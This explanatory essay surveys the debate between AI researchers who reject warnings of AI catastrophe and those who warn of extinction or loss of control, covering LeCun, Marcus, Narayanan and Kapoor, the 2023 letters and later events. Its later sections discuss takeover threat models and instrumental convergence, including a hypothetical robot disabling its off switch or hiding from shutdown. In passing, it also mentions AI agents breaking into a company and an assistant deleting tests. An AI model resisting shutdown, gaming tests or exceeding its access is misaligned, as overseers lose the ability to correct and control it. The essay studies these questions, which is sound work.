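# Why some AI researchers want AI development to continue but reject warnings of catastrophe

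## What is the dispute about, and who takes which side?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with human thought, such as writing, translating or recognising a face. The people who study and build it disagree about how dangerous it is. Since 2023, several of the field's most prominent scientists and the heads of companies that make the most capable systems have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Other researchers reject the warning. Some distrust the AI industry altogether. Others think companies exaggerate what AI can do and regard talk of extinction as mistaken or harmful, but still want engineers to build AI and the public to use it.

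Yann LeCun is the best-known person who holds all of these views. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of extinction. LeCun has "zero concerns" about it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he calls Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". LeCun thinks engineers can design advanced AI to stay under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who developed their joint work at Princeton University, draw more on economics and history than on engineering. They argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly as institutions learn to use it.

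### Terms

The participants sometimes use the same term to mean different things, so the table gives each term one meaning. The examples are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hype | Claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence | A firm advertises a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer after trying it only on parking fines |
| Present harm | Damage that AI systems in use already do to identifiable people or institutions, such as discrimination, fraud or lost privacy | A father sends money to a fraudster who phones him in a cloned copy of his daughter's voice |
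| Catastrophic risk | The chance that AI causes death or disruption on the scale of a society or the world | Criminals use AI to black out a country's power grid for a month |
| Existential risk | The chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future | AI systems come to run armies, banks and farms, and people can never take them back |
| Harm-focused agenda | Research and policy work that starts from documented damage done by AI systems in use; often called AI ethics | A team audits a hiring program and finds that it marks down women's applications |
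| Risk-focused agenda | Research and policy work that starts from severe damage that more capable AI might do; often called AI safety | A team checks whether an unreleased model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend | A user asks for a program that passes its tests, and the assistant repairs the program instead of deleting the tests |
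| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field | One system beats the best surgeon at diagnosis and the best barrister at argument |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, as distinct from its invention | A local hospital starts using scan-reading software ten years after the first demonstration |
| Resilience | A policy of strengthening society's defences and its power to recover, in place of restricting who may build a technology | Banks call customers back before large transfers, and voice-cloning software stays legal |
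| Open-weight model | An AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | A student runs a chatbot on a laptop with no internet connection |
| Loss of control | A situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it | An email assistant goes on deleting messages after its owner tells it to stop |

Existential risks are a small part of the range of catastrophic risks. Humanity would recover from a month without electricity, even if many people died, but not from extinction. A researcher can therefore take AI-assisted attacks on power grids seriously and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense. Loss of control need not be catastrophic, as in the case of the email assistant. Researchers dispute whether small failures of that kind are evidence about much larger ones.

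### Two questions and four groups

Journalists tend to place the participants on a single scale from fear to enthusiasm. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide written by the news agency AFP, is typical. Its "doomers" include Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun is in the "go-faster camp" with the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, is in the cautious middle.

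This puts some people on the same side even though they disagree about whether AI development should continue. Yudkowsky wants the development of powerful AI to stop. Amodei, whose company sells some of the most capable AI in the world, regards stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). LeCun is enthusiastic about AI but not about everything the AI industry is doing. In June 2026, while raising $1 billion for his own venture, he predicted that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices (Constantin 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

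The single line combines two separate questions, whether AI development should continue and whether catastrophe should be a main concern of the field. Critics who object to a "catastrophic framing" have the second question in mind. A person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the other, so combining the answers gives four groups.

| | Catastrophe should be a main concern | Catastrophe should not be a main concern |
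|---|---|---|
| **AI development should continue, perhaps more slowly** | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis | Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| **AI development should stop, or the industry should change course** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Emily Bender |

The people in the top left of the table, who include Amodei and Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis, puzzle many outsiders because they build the thing they warn about. Amodei explains his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, so a careful builder can reduce it. He also dislikes how AFP's writers grouped him. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a January essay in which he criticised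 the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. In the same essay, he wrote that real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023.

Yudkowsky and Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that AI cannot be built carefully with present knowledge. Others largely agree with them, but not completely. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown with China. But if China's leaders were determined to race regardless, Lifland would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

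Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the warnings and much of the industry that issues them. She objects to how companies gather their data and treat their workers, and to the habit of describing software as if it had a mind. Her views on hype and extinction are close to LeCun's, but the two disagree strongly about whether today's AI companies are doing something worthwhile.

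"Continue" can also mean several things. A person may want no limits, a slower pace, a pause for only the largest systems, or a ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI, such as everyday chatbots, alone. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement calling for such a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signers want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

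Several well-known critics don't fit neatly into the table. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed the 2023 call for a pause, even though one of his long-held views would seem to place him on LeCun's side. He has argued for years that companies oversell language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. The two positions are consistent if the worry is about widespread use of unreliable machines rather than about brilliant ones, and the organisers of the pause made room for that view. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute told readers who considered human-level AI to be hype that this was "OK", since malicious users could already do damage with existing systems.

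Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, has written with Bender and shares Bender's criticisms of the industry, but she does not want AI development to stop. She founded and runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does AI research, and she objects to who builds AI and who benefits from it. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell does not want AI development to stop either. In 2023 she worked for Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models.

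### The letters of 2023

The sides took their present shape over about ten weeks in 2023. In March, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. They said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general".

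The signatories raised both near-term and long-term concerns. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all jobs, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, all signed. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, but the major labs did not pause.

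The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model, which it describes as stringing words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

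Two of their arguments recur throughout the dispute. The first is that imagined "powerful digital minds" draw attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. The second is that people who come to see an AI system as an agent with a will of its own stop holding its makers responsible for what it does. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They did not ask anyone to stop building, and wrote that "we should be building machines that work for us".

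They also accused the letter's writers of addressing none of the ongoing harms, which is slightly overstated. The letter's opening concerns included propaganda, and its demands included legal liability for harm caused by AI and a system of audits. It did leave out the workers who filter disturbing text and the artists whose pictures companies use for training. In its FAQ, dated the same day as the reply, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as serious problems, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges".

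On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signers. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed.

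The March letter called for a pause in AI development, whereas the May statement made a claim about priorities and did not call for a slowdown. The head of an AI company could therefore sign the statement and keep training larger models. Amodei has since confirmed that he saw the two differently, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

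### September 2026

Most of this argument stayed among specialists for three years, until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that they are not saying this as a marketing stunt.

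Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). X counts views rather than people, so the true number was probably lower, but still very large for a message about AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sceptics could repeat their answer to earlier warnings, that such warnings are a way for AI companies to make their products look all-powerful.

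Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Mok (2026) reproduced the exchange in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* and fairly objected that such percentages are personal guesses, over time spans that look just as arbitrary.

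Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than of danger. He told Mills (2026), for the Axios report *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. This counts against the marketing theory in his case, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

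This resignation drew wide attention, which earlier ones over safety had not. To explain why, Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, pointed to the preceding months, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face and AI had produced striking results in mathematics. People outside the industry were already uneasy. Lambert also observed that the view of AI risk that reached the general public was one of the most extreme.

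Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate of improvement, but not to halt it. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed the essay within the day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) described similar earlier calls from Anthropic in June and from Altman in July. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, also petitioned the US government in July to help set the pace. Mok did not doubt that the executives were worried, but warned readers to remember their commercial and political interests.

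The essay moved people who already feared catastrophe towards building AI more slowly. It did not change LeCun's mind. Less than three weeks later, he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" and gave his opinion of Amodei.

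## How can someone think AI is overhyped and still want it built?

LeCun's talk of a bubble is compatible with his raising money for an AI company, because a person can reject a claim about a technology and still want the technology. Critics of hype usually have one or more of four kinds of claim in mind:

- Claims about what AI can do now. A solicitor may refuse to let a chatbot draft a contract and still use it every day to shorten letters.
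- Claims about timing. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 has no reason to stop working on it because others expect it in 2028.
- Claims about particular products. A nurse who wants her hospital to switch off a useless alarm would probably welcome one that worked.
- Claims about the route to general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. An engineer who thinks language models will never get there may want money to try something else, as LeCun does.

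Refuting a critic requires evidence about the claim the critic rejects. For example, a chatbot's exam results don't show whether a hospital alarm works.

### Predictive and generative AI

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) trace much of the confusion to the word "AI". They imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. People there argue bitterly about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call the term's breadth the "single most confusing thing about AI".

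In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor treat two types of AI very differently. Generative AI produces text, pictures, sound or computer code. Predictive AI estimates what will happen, often to a particular person, so that institutions such as courts, employers and insurers can decide how to treat them. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "snake oil" if it "does not and cannot work as advertised", and they find most of it among predictive products.

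One of their cases is an 85-year-old American whose insurer used software that estimated she would need 17 days of care. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walking frame without help, but the insurer stopped paying. Other companies offer to judge from a 30-second video how warm or kind a job applicant is, and have released no evidence that anyone can check. Some courts use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant should go free before trial. MIT's Sloan business school reported Narayanan's estimate that such tools are less than 70% accurate at best.

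Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictive AI of this kind will probably never work, because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. They are much more hopeful about generative AI, whose progress they call "genuine and remarkable", although they also compare its release to handing everyone in the world a free buzzsaw. They use chatbots to format citations and to help them read papers in unfamiliar fields, and they encourage their students at Princeton to use AI. They expect most knowledge industries to benefit in some way.

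Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that critics hold predictive AI to the wrong standard, because the alternative to a risk score is human judgement, which is often worse. This is a good argument against giving up on prediction altogether, but a weaker defence of the products on sale. A court can compare a tool with its judges only if it knows how accurate the tool is, and the sellers' figures can be badly wrong.

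### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a program that reads patients' records every few minutes and scores their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

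Epic reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%, meaning that if one patient gets sepsis and another doesn't, the program gives the first one the higher score that often. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the program against nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital and found an accuracy of 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The program raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight people to find one case. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

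Much of the explanation is that the program had learned from a clue that came too late. Engineers build a tool like this by giving it old records with known outcomes, and it picks out whatever tends to go with each outcome. Epic's records included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order them when they suspect sepsis, so an order is an excellent sign of a later sepsis diagnosis. On a ward, however, the order appears only after a doctor has noticed the problem, and by then a warning is of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call the clue "a feature from the future". Using later information to "predict" earlier events is one form of data leakage, which Kapoor explains in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* as a failure to keep the data that builds a model separate from the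 data that tests it.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how a second Michigan team measured the effect directly, using the scores that the program had given to 77,000 patients. Over the whole hospital stay, accuracy was 87%. When the researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 62%. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test, it was 53%, so the program was close to useless when doctors didn't already suspect sepsis.

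Epic disputed the first study. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong under the company's own definition, which identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted. But he thought that definition was no help to a hospital that wanted an early warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to argue that complex models hide errors, but it is a weaker example of that problem. The program was a form of logistic regression, a simple, standard statistical method, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The trouble came from the inputs Epic's engineers used and the outcome they chose for it to predict, and they could change both.

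They did so in a second version, released in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found an accuracy of 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the original at the same sites. It still scored 80% to 90% when they counted only the scores from before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remain a problem. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

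The critics were right about one product, but a much better one now exists. Its success is some evidence against dismissing predictive AI as a whole. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor on courts and employers, because predicting a defendant's conduct over the next two years is unlike detecting sepsis, which has measurable signs in the blood.

### What Marcus and Mitchell want instead

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist by training, mainly criticizes how AI is being built. Today's language models use deep learning, a method in which a network of simple units learns patterns from large amounts of data. In a presentation at the International Monetary Fund, Marcus repeated a line he wrote in 2012, calling deep learning "a better ladder" and adding that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. He listed three things that people do and current systems do badly: forming abstract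 ideas, reasoning about the world, and understanding a sentence as a whole built from its parts.

In the Carnegie Council interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus said researchers should stop putting all their attention on language models, which he thought were "not actually the right solution". He wants them to combine methods. "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own", he wrote in a passage quoted in Hendrix's *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The usual proposal combines neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules and whose steps a person can inspect. In a 2023 AFP report carried by TerraDaily, Marcus said that AI "not yet invented" might help with science, medicine and the care of old people.

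Marcus also criticises the finances of generative AI. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he recalls first warning in August 2023 that it might be a commercial dud, and says that price wars and the cost of training have prevented profits. He allows that reliability may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions of dollars that investors are putting in. AI could still be very useful even if they lose their money, just as many Victorian investors lost theirs on railways that carried passengers for the next hundred years.

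Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist (not Margaret Mitchell of the "stochastic parrots" paper), is more concerned with how to tell what a machine can do. Her recent papers include *Distinguishing performance from competence in evaluations of humanlike abstract reasoning* (2026), written with Beger and others, and the distinction in the title is central to her work. Performance is the score on a test, and competence is the ability the score is supposed to measure. A pupil who has memorised last year's answers will do well on last year's paper, so the teacher has to change the questions to find out whether the pupil understands the subject.

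*A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the transcript of a public discussion at Princeton with Narayanan and Mitchell, includes one of Mitchell's examples. She had asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and told her there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot passed her request to a separate image generator and could not see the picture. A user who judged the system by its fluent reply would have badly misjudged its abilities, but the fault was in how its makers had connected the two programs.

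Mitchell's remedy is better experiments. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes her keynote on the subject at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. She has since published a set of principles for such tests. Running them doesn't require anyone to stop building AI, and developers who want reliable systems need the same tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar complaint about professional exams. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that shows little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and a lawyer's hardest work has no single right answer to mark. They would rather have developers build a product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. They report that in such tests, AI has usually helped people modestly with their jobs and has seldom replaced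 them.

### Marcus on extinction

CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement that followed it. He asked why people who believed in existential risk were working on the technology at all. He returned to the subject two days after Jacob Coxon posted about his resignation, when Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

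Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but doesn't share that belief. Marcus doesn't expect machines to try to take over the world any time soon, though he thinks it is "presumably true eventually" that they will be superintelligent. Even if both were true and nobody could unplug the machines, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone in that camp do this with any sophistication. He thinks they underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work, and he adds that their warnings have mostly made AI companies richer.

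Marcus considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best attempt he knows of to argue that AI threatens catastrophe. He thought its account of how AI would kill everyone was weak, but his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered the general objection. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that the extinction story in their book is one possible course of events, not a specific forecast. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the steps, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include both men, support this in *The Problem* with the history of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having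 won a match against the weakest human professional to never losing one against the strongest. They see no reason for progress to stop at human level in other fields. They also don't think a machine would need to hate people to kill them. They argue that almost any goal gives a powerful system reason to gather resources and prevent interference, and people could die as a side effect.

The Go comparison makes it plausible that a far more capable opponent would win. But the rules of Go define winning, and a machine that had won a struggle with humanity might leave many survivors because it had nothing to gain from hunting down the last of them. In *More Was Possible*, Collier notes that even people who campaign for AI safety disagree about whether AI domination would lead to extinction. Marcus's demand, however, is hard for anyone to satisfy. If Yudkowsky gives a detailed scenario, it reads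 like science fiction, and if he gives none, he seems to be avoiding the question.

Marcus has a good reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, but his argument is much weaker against the other kind of existential risk, a permanent loss of control. If a superintelligence took control and left everyone alive, his doubts about extinction would have been right, but almost nobody would call the result good.

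Gary Marcus also does not think the technology is safe. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagreed about the timing. Later in September he argued that the companies could not regulate themselves (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure exposed (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

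### How have the sceptics' forecasts held up?

Two tests bear on sceptics' claims about AI's abilities. The first, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

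The second is the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

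These results count most against broad claims about what AI cannot do now. Anyone who said in early 2026 that AI could not learn an unfamiliar task by exploring, or could not do paid professional work, needs to withdraw or greatly narrow that claim. The complaint about bar exams doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index, which uses the sort of work that clients buy and so comes much closer than an exam to the test that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

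The narrower claim that AI is unreliable still holds. The best system fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who doesn't know in advance which ones will fall short has to check them all. A company that advertised the system as a replacement for freelancers would be overhyping it. But the previous year's score was 2.5%, so a critic who relies on this argument should expect to revise it often.

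The case for long timelines also looks weaker. Neither test measures superintelligence, and Marcus could be right that it isn't close. But in March the under-1% score made it reasonable to think that this kind of learning was years away, and it took only eight months. Forecasts of how quickly businesses will use such systems are a separate matter, because a model can improve much faster than a company can reorganise its work.

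The evidence on whether language models are the right route is harder to interpret. If systems built around them keep passing tests meant to expose their limits, the approach Marcus doubted starts to look adequate, at least for many purposes. He could reply that many of these products now write and run ordinary computer programs as they work, which is arguably the mixture of neural and symbolic methods he recommended. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also shows that the set-up around a model matters a lot. The reply is reasonable, but it makes his view difficult to refute unless he says beforehand which systems would count as hybrids.

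Direct evidence for adding symbolic methods is encouraging but small in scale. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program that solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Joined to a neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and the combination did better than either alone. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so for now the case for the hybrid rests on its low cost and on people being able to read its reasoning.

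Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence is still sound, because you can't tell from a score alone how a system got its answers. The distinction matters more to a hospital that needs to know what will happen with an unusual patient than to a client who has received a good piece of work. Criticism of particular products also still stands, because GPT-6.2 Astra's results in a puzzle game don't improve the first version of Epic's program in the hospitals that still run it.

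## Why does Yann LeCun say advanced AI will stay under human control?

Marcus doubts that machines will try to take over soon. LeCun makes a stronger claim, that engineers can build machines cleverer than people and still control them. He doesn't expect AI to stay weak. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by a senior Google executive, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. His confidence rests on four premises, which he has defended in papers, lectures and interviews over several years:

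1. Language models lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well, so today's AI is too limited to take over.
2. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
3. Engineers can design future systems to act only in pursuit of the objectives people give them, within built-in limits.
4. Progress will be gradual, so engineers will find and fix faults as they did in jet engines.

### What language models lack

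A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the vocabulary is finite, the model can give every possible next token a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun thinks the method that works for text fails for the physical world. He wants AI to have a world model, a program that predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model can compare the likely results of several plans before it acts.

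LeCun repeated the case in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said no robot can do what a 10-year-old manages without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere a person could, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He also asked how anyone could be sure a system would act safely if it couldn't predict the consequences of its own actions.

LeCun's lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), compare the amount of data a language model learns from with the amount a child takes in. A language model of the time learned from about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 20 million bytes a second passing along the optic nerves, and so has taken in about 50 times as much data. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the visual data is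 repetition (a wall looks the same from one second to the next) and children born blind acquire common sense without it.

The slides also contain a mathematical argument that language models can never be reliable. If each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign.

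This argument is weaker now than when LeCun made it, because it assumes that a system can never recover from a mistake. Current systems reread their work, run the programs they write and discard attempts that fail. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things language models did poorly. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he accepted in Seoul that AI can prove theorems. LeCun's reply, which he gave to Manyika, is that a system is no longer a pure language model if it generates many candidate answers and uses a second component to choose among them. That is a fair description, but it doesn't make the improved systems any less capable.

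A better reply to the first premise is that an AI system can be dangerous without being able to load a dishwasher. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI mostly repeats knowledge people have already gathered and isn't clever enough to control humanity, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. The Korean site iNews24 reported these remarks in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Software is a large exception because banks, hospitals and power grids depend on it, and a system that writes excellent code has much of what it needs to break into them. LeCun is probably right that today's AI couldn't rule the world, but clumsy robots are poor evidence about the damage AI could do through a computer.

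### Would a clever machine seek power?

LeCun calls the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He argues that people compete for status because they evolved as social animals. A machine could solve problems well without having that urge, just as many brilliant people have no interest in being in charge.

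Yudkowsky and Soares give the standard reply, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering a cup and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it sets out at once and 1 if it first disables its off switch. A robot that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money and computing power are similarly useful because they help with nearly any task.

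LeCun debated the coffee example with Russell and Bengio on Facebook in 2019. He replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal without safeguards. A penalty of 0.5 for touching the switch would be enough to deter the robot from disabling it, because doing so would then bring an expected score of only 0.5. But the robot could still reduce the chance of a shutdown by locking the kitchen door behind it or taking a route where nobody would see it, and the designer has not penalised either action.

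Instrumental convergence also applies only to a system that searches widely for the best plan, over a long enough period for power to be worth acquiring. A chess program doesn't stop its opponent from unplugging it, because its plans consist only of moves on the board. It is reasonable to doubt that today's language models search in this way, but that doubt is less reassuring about the machines LeCun wants to build, whose plans would cover the physical world. With a good world model, such a machine would predict that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

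The second premise is therefore true but doesn't show that AI is safe. A machine with no wish to dominate can still have a reason to resist interference, unless its designers write the right limits into it.

### How LeCun's design works

LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). Imagine that a household robot with this design has to carry hot tea across a room where a toddler is playing. It would go through seven steps:

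1. **Perception.** A network turns the camera images into a compact description of the room, including the positions of the tea and the child.
2. **Proposal.** The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, suggests a sequence of actions, such as walking straight across.
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts the state of the room after each action.
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
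5. **Planning.** The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, and repeats the earlier steps as often as necessary.
6. **Action.** The robot carries out only the first action or two, then looks at the room again and makes a new plan.
7. **Memory.** The robot stores what happened and what it cost, and uses the record for later training.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and such predictive models have been standard in control engineering since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns the world model and part of the cost function from experience.

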